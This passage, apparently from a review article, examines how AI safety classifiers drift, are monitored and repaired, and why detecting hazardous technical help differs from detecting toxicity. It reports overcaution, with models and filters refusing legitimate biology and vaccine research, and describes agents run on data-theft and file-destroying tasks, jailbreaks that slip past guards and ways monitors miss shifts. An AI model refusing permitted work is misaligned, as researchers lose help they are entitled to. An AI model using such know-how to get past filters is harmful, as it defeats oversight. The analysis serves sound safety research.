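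Policy explains less of the results in *BraveGuard* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026), because the harms it tested are much closer to what ordinary guard policies forbid. In the study, an agent called OpenClaw carried out harmful tasks, such as stealing data or destroying files, with four different language models in control. Llama Guard 3 caught between 0.5% and 7% of the unsafe runs, and Qwen3Guard 8B caught between 1% and 4%. A likelier explanation for these low rates is that each step looks innocent on its own and the harm comes from combining them. Reading a settings file and uploading a document, for example, are both normal things to do.

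The team then trained three guards from the same families on records of agent runs, and recall rose to between 80% and 93%. The variety of the training tasks seemed to matter. One guard caught 61% of unsafe runs after training on a fixed list of risks, 80% after the team added threats from recent research, and 91% after it also added tasks based on the guard's earlier mistakes. These steps may also have increased the amount of training data, which could account for some of the gain.

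The retrained guards still raised many false alarms. Across the four models, the retrained Llama Guard caught 89% of the unsafe runs, but its published scores imply that it also flagged about 31% of the safe ones. If one run in a hundred were unsafe, about 97% of its flags would be wrong. That figure may be too high, because the safe runs probably came mostly from agents that refused or failed a harmful task, and ordinary work should look less suspicious.

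Even a guard built for agents can perform poorly on a new set of records. On the ATBench benchmark, the Qwen version of AgentDoG caught 96% of unsafe runs and was right 87% of the time, far better than on HINTBench. Feng, Du and colleagues point out that ATBench records follow the format AgentDoG was trained on. The two benchmarks also differ in what they count as unsafe, so format may not be the only reason for the gap.

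These gaps can sharply lower a filter's overall recall as people start to use agents. Suppose a filter catches 95% of unsafe prompts but only 3% of unsafe agent runs. If agent runs grow from 1% to 40% of all unsafe traffic, its overall recall falls from 94% to 58%, even though its recall on each type of traffic hasn't changed.

### Training on the same case in several formats

One remedy for a guard that has learned to associate harm with a particular format is to train it on the same harm in many formats. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 1,000 cases from WildGuard's data, Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails and ToxicChat as conversations, records of one agent and records of several agents working together. They then trained the smallest Qwen3Guard, which has 0.6 billion parameters, on all the versions.

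Part of the training rewards the guard for representing versions of the same case similarly. For two versions i and p with the same label, it lowers the loss

−log [exp(z<sub>i</sub> · z<sub>p</sub> / τ) / Σ<sub>a</sub> exp(z<sub>i</sub> · z<sub>a</sub> / τ)],

where each z is the guard's internal representation of a text, τ is a constant, and the sum covers p and examples from other cases or with other labels. The loss is small when z<sub>i</sub> is much closer to z<sub>p</sub> than to the rest. Another part of the training penalises the guard for being more confident about one version than its accuracy on the others justifies.

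| Test | F1 before | F1 after | F1 after, without the similarity loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench (agent records) | 9.8 | 66.4 | 42.6 |
| PolicyGuardBench (rules supplied with the input) | 4.3 | 64.8 | 37.6 |
| DynaBench (rules supplied with the input) | 56.7 | 74.9 | 64.4 |

On eight tests with ordinary prompts and replies, F1 changed by about a point at most, so the guard kept its earlier performance. Its calibration error on ATBench fell from 49% to 8%, but only to 26% without the confidence penalty.

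UniGuard's ATBench score is less impressive than it looks. In the version of ATBench that Feng, Du and colleagues used, half of the runs are unsafe, so a program that flagged every run would have an F1 of 66.7. If Pham and colleagues' version has a similar mix, UniGuard's 66.4 could come largely from flagging more runs. UniGuard's training data also included agent records, so ATBench only tests it on a new way of writing them. The comparison between guards trained with and without the similarity loss is more useful, because both were trained on the same cases.

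### How little real traffic researchers have published

Almost all of these tests replace at least one part of a real deployment with something artificial. Sahoo and colleagues simulated the update. Duan used real updates, as did Shire and Kim, but both studies ran them on fixed sets of test prompts. Feng, Du and colleagues used a real agent but gave it tasks from a benchmark. Pham and colleagues trained entirely on synthetic data and call for records from real deployments.

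Wang and colleagues came a little closer to real traffic with 60 extra cases modelled on safety audits of office agents inside a company. Qwen3Guard and ShieldGemma caught none of the 30 unsafe ones. But the researchers rewrote the cases to remove private details and released no original logs, so outsiders can't check how closely the cases resemble what happened. Public collections of chatbot messages, such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, contain real traffic but don't record how a deployed filter performed on it before and after a change.

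The Gemini study has the best evidence from real traffic, though only about false alarms. The harmless short prompts in its training data included traffic from one Google product, while the test set used coding prompts from another. Kramár and colleagues had also chosen the thresholds without coding prompts, so both the users and their purpose were new. The probes still flagged only 0.1% to 1.9% of the harmless prompts, and the selected probe flagged 0.7%.

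Even that many false positives could be too many if attacks are rare. The selected probe caught about 91% of short attacks, but if one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, only about 1.3% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks. The study doesn't give Google's actual rate of attacks, which might be much higher or lower.

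## Can a deployed filter's decline be noticed and repaired?

Most messages never get a label, and an operator can't recalculate a filter's recall until people label some recent traffic, which can take weeks. Until then, the operator has only the messages, the filter's scores and sometimes its internal activations. Three 2026 studies test how much these can show about a filter's decline.

### Comparing new scores with old ones

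The simplest monitor checks whether a filter's recent scores look like its earlier ones. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic,

D = max<sub>s</sub> |F<sub>new</sub>(s) − F<sub>old</sub>(s)|,

where F<sub>old</sub>(s) is the share of scores at or below s in a fixed reference sample, and F<sub>new</sub>(s) is the same share among the latest 100 or 200 messages. If 90% of the old scores were at or below 0.2 but only 60% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.3.

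The monitor recalculates D after every message, so it has many chances to raise a false alarm. To allow for this, Leong ran it on 50 streams of unchanged traffic, recorded the highest D in each, and set the alarm threshold at the 97th percentile of those 50 values. About 3% of unchanged streams should then trigger an alarm. The measured rates ranged from 2% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier.

Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a new kind. The table gives the average number of new prompts before the alarm went off. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small classifiers that Leong fine-tuned on WildGuard's data.

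| New prompts | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased harmful requests | 28 | 35 | 70 | 86 |
| Harmful requests in Singlish | 32 | 33 | 94 | 83 |
| Harmful requests inside long harmless text | 25 | 30 | 47 | 44 |
| Published jailbreaks | 24 | 25 | 42 | 28 |
| Harmful requests with text added to fool DeBERTa | 37 | 25 | 28 | 28 |

All 800 streams triggered an alarm, but Leong counts only 87% of them as successes. In the other 13%, either the alarm came before the change or a matching stream without the change also triggered one.

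These short delays measure how fast the scores changed, not how fast accuracy fell. The traffic switched from harmless to mostly harmful prompts, so a perfect filter would also have triggered the alarm. In the third row, the software cut each prompt off after 1,000 characters. This left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 prompts, so the monitor was mostly detecting a harmless change of format.

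A filter can also fail without its scores changing much. Leong tested the monitor on 22 prompts with added text that had caused DeBERTa to give them very low scores. The monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs, partly because harmful prompts with low scores look like normal traffic. The small number of prompts also contributed, since the monitor missed them in 26 of 40 runs even with Llama Guard, which scored most of them as unsafe.

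Varied but harmless traffic can also raise false alarms. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, the false alarm rate for DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm threshold on a sample of the mixed traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%. An operator therefore needs a reference sample that resembles the prompts its users actually send.

### Abstaining after an alarm

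An operator who detects a filter's decline needs a temporary measure until the filter is repaired. One option is conformal prediction, which replaces each verdict with a set of plausible labels. The filter abstains unless the set contains exactly one label.

For each labelled example, the method calculates 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. It then finds a value q such that about 90% of these results are at most q. For a new message, the set includes every label to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

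Suppose q is 0.3. A message with a 90% chance of being unsafe gets the set {unsafe}, because 1 − 0.9 is below 0.3 and 1 − 0.1 is not. A message with a 50% chance of being unsafe gets an empty set, so the filter abstains. If q were 0.6, the second message would get both labels, and the filter would still abstain.

If new messages come from the same distribution as the labelled examples, the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time. This share is called the coverage. A shift breaks the guarantee, and weighted conformal prediction tries to restore it by giving each labelled example x the weight

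w(x) = p<sub>new</sub>(x) / p<sub>old</sub>(x),

so that examples resembling the new traffic count for more when choosing q. These probabilities are unknown. Leong estimated the ratio by training a simple classifier to tell old messages from new ones, and limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10.

On paraphrased requests, the weights raised DeBERTa's coverage from 39.5% to 78.5% but did almost nothing for the other three filters. Each message was described by hundreds or thousands of numbers, which let the simple classifier separate old messages from new ones perfectly. Every labelled example therefore got the same minimum weight, which had no more effect than leaving the examples unweighted. Compressing each description to 32 numbers solved this on the jailbreaks, where coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma.

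It's unclear how useful this would be in practice, because Leong didn't measure how often the filters abstained. A set with both labels always contains the correct one, so a filter that abstained on every message could have 100% coverage. Also, the labelled examples were all safe and the new prompts all unsafe, a harsher change than the method is designed for.

### Looking for harmful changes

A small change in traffic can matter more than a large one. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) therefore track several signals and raise an alarm if any signal passes its threshold. They trained a small toxicity classifier on early comments from the Civil Comments dataset and tested it on later ones. They trained another on Jigsaw's comments and tested it on DynaHate, a set of hate speech written to fool classifiers. Asterisks in the table mark alarms.

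| Signal | Needs human labels | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in character sequences | No | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Rise in the classifier's uncertainty | No | 0.007 | 0.219* |
| Rise in average toxicity score | No | −0.001 | 0.141* |
| Rise in attacks on identity groups | Yes | 0.033* | not available |
| Rise in toxic comments missed, as a share of all comments | Yes | 0.012* | 0.131* |

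Xin and colleagues conclude that tracking overall changes in language isn't enough. The Civil Comments results support a stronger conclusion, that monitoring without human labels can miss a shift. Every signal that triggered an alarm there depended on human labels, while the label-free signals, including the classifier's own uncertainty, hardly changed. On DynaHate, rises in uncertainty and average toxicity score did trigger alarms, but that shift was a switch to a different dataset. The study reports monitor results only for these two shifts, so it doesn't show how often unchanged traffic would trigger alarms.

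After an alarm, the method retrains the classifier on 800 examples, mostly toxic ones it is likely to miss and harmless ones it is likely to flag. On DynaHate, recall rose from 71% to 85% but, judging from the published figures, the false positive rate also rose, from about 63% to 71%. Xin and colleagues chose the retrained model's threshold to reach 85% recall on labelled DynaHate comments and left the original model's threshold unchanged, so much of the gain in recall could have come from the new threshold alone.

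The comparison with retraining on 800 random examples has another problem. On both datasets, the chosen examples reportedly led to higher recall but also to a larger share of comments that were toxic and missed. Both can't be true on the same test comments, because higher recall means fewer toxic comments are missed, so the reported advantage is unreliable.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, also try to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, using disagreement between several models. They report few false alarms on harmless shifts, but they tested the method on hospital data, not on safety filters.

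### Estimating whether each verdict is right

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, estimate how likely each of a filter's verdicts is to be wrong. They train one probe on the filter's activations for items it called safe and another for items it called unsafe. The signs of an error differ between the two groups, because a wrong "safe" verdict means the filter missed something, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict is a false alarm. Separate probes beat a shared one in all 60 comparisons.

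The system reverses any verdict whose estimated chance of being correct is below one half. The probes learned from labels that GPT-5-Nano assigned under a written policy. The table gives percentages on two datasets of prompts with replies, before and after the corrections. Beaver is a classifier that outputs a harm score.

| Dataset and filter | Missed unsafe items recovered | Agreement with GPT-5-Nano | Agreement with human labels |
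|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF: Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 86.4 → 92.6 | 89.2 → 92.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: WildGuard | 38 | 90.6 → 93.2 | 91.7 → 92.3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: Beaver | 81 | 78.7 → 92.0 | 81.3 → 91.6 |
| WildGuardMix: Llama Guard 3 | 35 | 92.3 → 94.3 | 95.0 → 94.6 |
| WildGuardMix: WildGuard | 29 | 93.2 → 94.5 | 98.7 → 95.7 |
| WildGuardMix: Beaver | 55 | 89.8 → 93.3 | 90.3 → 93.8 |

Agreement with GPT-5-Nano rose every time, but agreement with people fell in two cases. The larger fall is partly because WildGuard had trained on many of these items, so its starting score was unusually high. Still, the fall shows that the probes learn the judge's mistakes as well as its policy. The probes also need many labeled items, about 13,000 for PKU-SafeRLHF.

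Llama Guard's activations contain information that its final score doesn't. On PKU-SafeRLHF, probes that read only the score recovered 22% of the missed items, while probes that read the activations recovered 70%.

To detect drift, the system counts verdicts with a low estimated chance of being correct and raises an alarm when they stay more frequent than usual. Sandoval and Topcu tested this with Llama Guard by adding a harm category that the probes had not been trained on and steadily increasing its share of traffic from 0% to 30% over 19,000 items. They ran the test ten times for each of ten categories. The alarm went off in every run, typically when the new category had reached 11.5% of traffic. By then, roughly 400 items from that category would have arrived.

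A KS monitor on the filter's scores also detected all 100 changes, at a typical share of 13.4%. It raised no false alarms on 90 unchanged streams, while the new monitor raised 14. A more sensitive KS threshold might have closed the small gap, so the case for the new method rests more on correcting verdicts than on detecting drift.

### Changes that leave no trace

A label-free monitor can't detect a change in what should count as unsafe if the messages stay the same. Suppose doctors discover that a popular supplement is dangerous when taken with a common medicine. People keep asking the same questions about it, so the filter's scores and activations don't change, but some answers that seemed harmless last month are now known to be dangerous.

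*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains why better statistics won't detect a change in the correct labels alone. Anything a monitor calculates only from the inputs has the same distribution as long as the inputs do. In the paper's tests, changing only the correct labels left every label-free measure exactly the same. An operator that rewrites its own policy knows to retrain the filter, but when the facts change instead, someone has to notice and relabel recent messages.

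### Choosing what people review

Reviewing a random sample of traffic is the most reliable way to find messages the filter missed, but it takes a lot of reading when harm is rare. Suppose one message in 1,000 is unsafe, and reviewers find nothing wrong in a random sample of 3,000 messages that the filter passed. When a random sample of n messages contains no unsafe ones, the 95% upper limit on the unsafe share is about 3/n, which is 0.1% in this case. A filter that caught nothing would pass unsafe messages at that same rate, so the review would barely rule out that possibility.

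Reviewing only flagged messages takes less work, but it corrects only one kind of error. Reviewers correct false alarms, and retraining makes the filter flag fewer messages like them. They never see the harmful messages the filter missed, so retraining doesn't teach it to catch more of those. Precision can therefore rise with every round of retraining while recall falls. User complaints also tend to reveal only false alarms, because someone whose harmful request succeeds has no reason to complain.

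Using a second classifier to choose what to review can have the same problem. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes one system, Lattice, that never learns from attacks its helper classifier also misses. Another system, AdaptiveGuard, adapts only when a message looks unusual, so it may never adapt to harmful messages written in ordinary language.

*Persona Guardrail* (2026) outlines a better procedure for a filter protecting AI agents. A stronger model judges real interactions without being told the filter's verdict. Reviewers then check cases where the two disagree, along with a sample of those where they agree. The agreements can reveal mistakes both models made, which is also why OpenAI kept some random messages in its 2022 labelling loop. If reviewers read one in 100 disagreements and one in 10,000 agreements, each miss found among the disagreements counts as about 100 misses,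 and each one found among the agreements counts as about 10,000. The resulting estimate of total misses is unbiased, but a single miss found among the agreements can change it enormously.

The procedure also puts all variants of an attack in the same set, either the examples used to design a repair or those used to test it. Otherwise, a repair could pass the test by recognising near-copies of the examples it was built on.

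### How much repair is needed?

Resetting the threshold is the easiest repair. After a model update that raises every probe score, an operator could choose a new threshold that flags 1% of recent traffic, which requires no labels. This works while nearly all traffic is harmless. But if attacks grew to 2% of traffic, a filter that always flagged 1% would miss at least half of them.

Sandoval and Topcu tried retraining only the probes. They allowed up to four attempts, each with 300 new labels, and used another 300 labels for testing. They accepted a repair if recall and the false positive rate were within 5 percentage points of their levels before the shift, or better. By that standard, they repaired 79 of 100 cases, typically with 600 labels in total.

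Calling some of these cases "repaired" overstates the improvement. The new probes caught more unsafe items than the old ones in only 44 of the 79 cases, and the typical gain was 1.4 points. The test sets were also too small to measure recall well. One case that had failed every attempt passed after the researchers fine-tuned the filter itself, but the unmodified filter with retrained probes also passed on a larger test of 2,820 items. The 300-item test used after the fine-tuning had only 47 unsafe items, so each one changed recall by more than 2 points.

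Repeated repairs can make harmful traffic look normal. After each repair, Sandoval and Topcu added the new harmful category to the monitor's reference traffic. In two of five longer tests, earlier categories eventually made up 42% and 54% of that reference, and a later category triggered no alarm. New labels were collected only after an alarm, so nobody could tell how much harm was getting through.

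### What do AI companies say about their own filters?

In its August 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy, as recorded by ConductAtlas, Anthropic promises to update its classifiers regularly using later monitoring, incidents, bug bounties and red-teaming. These sources can reveal requests that the live filter missed, so retraining doesn't depend only on the requests it flagged.

Anthropic's biology update for Fable 5 is an example of repair. The company consulted internal and outside experts on the new rules and checked that the retrained classifier still "generally" caught harmful and dual-use research requests. The announcement gives the reduction in diversions to the weaker model, but no miss rate from before or after the update. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the reduction came from more accurate classification and how much from a more permissive filter. The announcement also omits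 how much traffic people review and what would prompt another retraining.

Updating a filter can also make it flag more harmless requests. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* that a new classifier does this during routine coding and debugging. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes monitoring all tool use by the model's outside users for misaligned behaviour. This could expose harm that other safeguards missed, but it checks the model's behaviour and doesn't measure how well a filter works.

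The clearest public example of an unnoticed failure was a gap in coverage rather than drift. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons didn't run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people produced 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company had not noticed the gap earlier. A monitor that compares scores can't detect messages that were never scored, but comparing message and score counts would have exposed the gap.

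A filter can also run without producing a verdict. Leong asked three reasoning models, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate the risk of 100 prompts each, with answers limited to 16 tokens. None gave a usable score, because their hidden reasoning used up the limit. With 500 tokens, they scored nearly every prompt. Leong's software had recorded blank answers as the highest risk, so the fault showed up as many false alarms. Software that treated blanks as "safe" would have let every prompt through. Regularly sending known harmful test messages through the live system would catch this fault, and would also reveal a filter that had been left off.

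## How does detecting hazardous technical help differ from detecting toxic language?

A toxic comment does harm when someone reads it, and most readers can tell that it is hostile. Hazardous technical help is information or work that would help someone cause serious harm, for example with weapons or cyberattacks, and it often reads like a textbook. How much harm it does depends on whether the instructions work, who follows them and what that person could have found elsewhere.

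### What an answer makes possible

Amazon's release threshold shows how much work it can take to judge whether technical help is hazardous. According to *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), a model crosses the threshold if it could guide a non-expert to reliably make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with help that goes materially beyond public tools and research. Reading the model's answers isn't enough to check this, so an outside firm ran a study with nearly 800 participants. The study placed the model below the overall threshold, but found that the model meaningfully improved the technical parts of planning in the radiological domain. Amazon then strengthened its filters and monitoring for relevant topics. Because the threshold depends on what is already public, an answer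 that counts as dangerous today could stop counting as dangerous in a few years, once the information is easy to find.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, tried to grade answers by what they enable. Their benchmark has 2,400 hazardous and 600 harmless questions in 12 disciplines, from chemistry to law. Each answer gets the score

S = H × R × (E + N) / 8,

where H is the severity of the question (1 to 5), R is 0 for a refusal and 1 otherwise, E is how workable the answer is (1 to 4), and N is how much it adds to public knowledge (1 to 4). A vague answer to the most severe kind of question scores 1.25, about the same as a complete and novel answer to the mildest kind, which scores 1.

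Three doctoral candidates with relevant expertise rated answers to 173 questions. Each item took about 1.5 hours, plus 0.6 hours for each round of review. At that pace, one person would need about 1,500 hours to label 1,000 items once, not counting review. By contrast, Wulczyn and colleagues had crowd workers label more than 115,000 Wikipedia comments at least ten times each.

The experts agreed only moderately on overall harm, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.57, compared with 0.45 for personal attacks on Wikipedia. The scales and samples differ, so the comparison doesn't show that hazards are easier to judge, but it suggests that toxicity isn't obvious to everyone. The experts agreed much more on the narrower questions of how workable an answer was (0.81) and how much it added to public knowledge (0.77).

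Li and colleagues also altered key values in harmful answers so that the instructions would no longer work. Scores from their own method, which checks facts against outside sources, fell by 27% on average, while scores from a language model that gave one overall rating hardly changed. Factual mistakes may make instructions useless, but they don't stop an insult from being an insult. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also found that language models acting as judges agree more about sexual content and harassment than about malware.

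### When a scientist and an attacker ask the same question

Much biological knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it can serve good or bad ends. Anthropic gives the examples of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen they protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* points out that an honest researcher's questions can look just like a would-be attacker's.

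A classifier that reads only the question can't distinguish between two people who type the same words. If one in 10,000 people who ask a certain question means harm, the classifier can either allow the answer for everyone who asks or block it for everyone, and more training data won't change that.

Toxicity detection has a milder version of this problem. Sap and colleagues' annotators called fewer tweets offensive when they knew the author's likely dialect. The problem is milder because people who use a reclaimed slur among friends have little reason to hide who they are, while an attacker can benefit from posing as a scientist.

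Companies have therefore started to check who is asking. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to some Claude models with safeguards that allow more biology requests. Researchers want a toxicity classifier to treat speakers of different dialects alike, but verification treats users differently on purpose. This could still be unfair if a small laboratory finds it harder to prove its credentials than a large company does.

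### Scientific words as surface cues

In the Founta tweets, slurs and swear words were a strong cue for abuse. Virology terms are probably a much worse cue for hazardous help, because most of the people who use them are students, doctors and scientists.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of a language model and the agent software around it. Fourteen experts wrote 61 "Routine" tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional "Red-Team" tasks, in which the hazard becomes clear only from analysing the attached data. Nearly every combination refused the legitimate Routine tasks more often than the Red-Team tasks. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the Routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the Red-Team tasks.

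Most refusals came from the companies' filters rather than the models. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the Routine tasks, and the model declined 4%. These rates don't show how much more permissive the model is than the filter, because the model could not decline tasks the filter had already blocked.

The correlation of 0.91 between the two refusal rates is weak evidence for Wintermute and colleagues' conclusion that the filters mostly react to wording. A company that sets a low threshold will refuse more of everything, which produces a high correlation even if its filter responds to the biology rather than the wording. Half of the 16 combinations also use Anthropic models, probably behind similar filters.

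The higher refusal rate on legitimate work is better evidence. But the experts wrote the Red-Team tasks to avoid obvious warning words, while many Routine tasks contain them. The benchmark therefore tests what happens when hazardous requests lack warning words and legitimate ones contain them. It doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

When asked to judge the tasks instead of carrying them out, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the Red-Team tasks, up from 13%. The filters let few requests reach the models, so it's too early to tell how much reasoning helps.

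In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) kept the task constant and changed its target. Each of their 47 sets has three protein-design prompts: one about a harmless human protein, one about a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and one about a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls. Given the same prompts, 19 models had refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%.

To measure how well the refusals followed the risk, they used Youden's J,

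J = r − f,

where r is the share of the highest-risk prompts that a model refuses and f is the share of the harmless ones. A model that refuses both equally often has a J of 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.79, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at detecting the highest-risk prompts. A high refusal rate is therefore a poor sign that a model can tell the risky prompts from the others.

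However, J is reliable only if the labels are. A sample prompt from RefusalBench's highest tier asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be a step towards an antidote. A Routine task in BioSecBench-Refusal asks for molecules that bind to a snake toxin, and Wintermute and colleagues count it as legitimate because it resembles antivenom research. A model that refused both would raise its score on one benchmark and lower it on the other. RefusalBench assigns its tiers by the target's regulatory status, so a filter could score well by recognising the names of controlled organisms.

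### Both kinds of error in SciHazard

SciHazard's 600 harmless questions contain alarming words from the hazardous ones but are about defence, detection or emergency response. The table gives results for eight of the models. The last column is the average harm score, out of 5, of answers to hazardous questions, excluding refusals.

| Model | Harmless questions refused (%) | Hazardous questions refused (%) | Harm score when it answered |
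|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.8 | 82.2 | 3.37 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 18.3 | 81.4 | 3.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.8 | 61.2 | 2.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7 | 59.6 | 1.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.8 | 58.0 | 2.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.8 | 54.5 | 1.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.7 | 53.7 | 2.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 26.0 | 18.8 | 1.78 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused three-quarters of the harmless questions and only about half of the hazardous ones, so refusing at random would have been better. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, refused more of the hazardous questions and only 9% of the harmless ones. A high false positive rate is therefore avoidable even when harmless and hazardous questions share vocabulary. The results don't distinguish refusals by the model from blocks by a company's filter.

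GPT-5.4 refused few hazardous questions, but its answers had the lowest harm score in the table. A yes-or-no measure would count all those answers as misses, although many may have given only general or weak information. Such partial help matters more when detecting hazardous technical answers than when detecting insults, because a model can often answer part of a question safely.

Li and colleagues warn that high refusal rates can hide dangerous behaviour, because o3 and Grok gave some of the most harmful answers when they did answer. This comparison is rough, since each model answered a different selection of questions. Averaged over all hazardous questions, with refusals counted as 0, o3 scored 0.60 and GPT-5.4 scored 1.44, so o3 did better overall. Language models wrote the hazardous questions and assigned most of the severity levels. The questions range from mild to catastrophic, and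 an operator might reasonably allow answers to some of the mildest.

### Researchers turned away

Several biologists have described these false positives. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a researcher describes using ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek to plan the design of a Lassa fever vaccine in response to a call from the Nigerian government. The researcher asks what happens when safeguards against biological harm also restrict work meant to prevent disease.

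In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes leaving the coding agent Codex to work overnight before a deadline. A biology filter stopped the job and displayed a message that eligible researchers could apply for Trusted Access. When the user asked for only the permitted part of the answer, the same warning appeared. False positives are more disruptive with an agent, because one blocked step can stop hours of work.

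LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes the bioengineer Patrick Boyle on using frontier AI in May 2026: "my daily experience is one of frustration." Boyle helped create BioSecBench-Refusal, so his complaint and the benchmark's results aren't independent evidence. These accounts show that the problem exists, but not how common it is, because people whose requests go through rarely write about it.

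Even after the August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology classifier, requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design go to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic also deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin. Many of the blocks that researchers complain about may therefore be correct under the policy, in which case a more accurate classifier wouldn't remove them.

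### Rare requests and costly misses

Blocking requests that are probably harmless can make sense if a miss is bad enough. Suppose a miss costs k times as much as a false alarm. An operator who wants to minimise the total cost should flag any request whose probability of being unsafe is above

p = 1 / (1 + k).

If a missed hazard and a false alarm are equally bad, a filter should flag text that is more than 50% likely to be hazardous. If a miss is 10,000 times worse, the threshold drops to about 0.01%, and the filter could be justified even if nearly all its flags were false alarms, though the same precision would be absurd for a comment section.

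This argument has two weaknesses. First, blocking a vaccine researcher may also lead to deaths, so k could be much smaller than it seems. Second, the rule depends on accurate probabilities. Liu and colleagues found average calibration errors of more than 10 percentage points in guard models, and a classifier with errors that large can't reliably distinguish a risk of 0.01% from one of 1%.

Unsafe requests also seem to be much rarer than insults. Anthropic's latest weapons classifier flagged 0.05% of real queries, including false alarms, while 0.9% of random Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. The true share of unsafe queries could be higher if the classifier misses many of them. Low base rates reduce precision, as calculated earlier, and leave few real examples for training.

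Someone who wants a weapon has more reason to keep trying than someone who wants to get an insult past a filter. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts works is 63%.

A complex project needs many correct answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple model of a project with 50 steps, all of which must succeed. In its example, imperfect safeguards cut the chance of success by a factor of about 100,000. This result depends on treating the steps as independent. Suppose a project needs answers to 20 forbidden questions, and a filter misses half of such questions. If the misses are independent, the chance of getting all 20 answers is about one in a million. If a single jailbreak works on either every question or none, the chance is one-half. The paper therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks,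 which work on most questions in a domain.

Harm can also come from a series of messages that each look innocent. Harassment sometimes works this way too, but its target sees the whole pattern, whereas technical help may have no victim to complain until much later. Checking whole conversations helps, although Gemini's probes for detecting cyberattacks still missed a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns.

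### Training a classifier from written rules

Hazardous help is in some ways easier to detect than toxic language, because a company can concentrate on a few dangers and experts can often write down which information matters. Lee and colleagues, for example, gave each national security prompt a checklist of one to seven yes-or-no questions about what an answer would provide. Each question has a weight of 1 to 3 based on severity, and an answer's score is the total weight of the questions marked "yes" divided by the total weight of all the questions. Whether a reply contains a specific piece of information is less a matter of taste than whether a comment is rude.

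Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers turn such rules into training data. The starting point is a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted categories in plain language. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list covers subjects such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes school chemistry, cooking and common medicines. The process then works as follows:

1. A language model trained only to be helpful writes questions for every category.
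2. The same model writes harmful and harmless replies, and another model removes accidental refusals.
3. The team creates variations of the examples, including translations, paraphrases and disguised requests.
4. The team adds ordinary harmless messages from contractors and trains one classifier on inputs and another on outputs.

The output classifier estimates at every token whether the full reply will be harmful, so the system can stop the reply midway. To cover a new danger, the developers edit the list and repeat the process.

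With synthetic data, developers don't have to search for rare harmful messages, as OpenAI had to in 2022. They can also produce as many harmless lookalikes as they want. When Sharma and colleagues left out the examples from the permitted list, the classifiers became much worse at catching attacks under the same limits on false alarms. *HaloGuard 1.0* follows a similar approach with 1.26 million synthetic prompts, of which 35% are harmful and 48% are harmless but close to a forbidden category.

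The first Constitutional Classifiers resisted attacks well but refused too many requests to be usable. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated 4,720 hours, nobody found a method that got sufficiently detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai.

An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, blocked 95% of a large set of jailbreak attempts that used methods absent from its training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. With a broader constitution that covered other weapons too, the improved method had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on real traffic. This fits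 the idea that narrow domains are easier, although the two constitutions differ in other ways.

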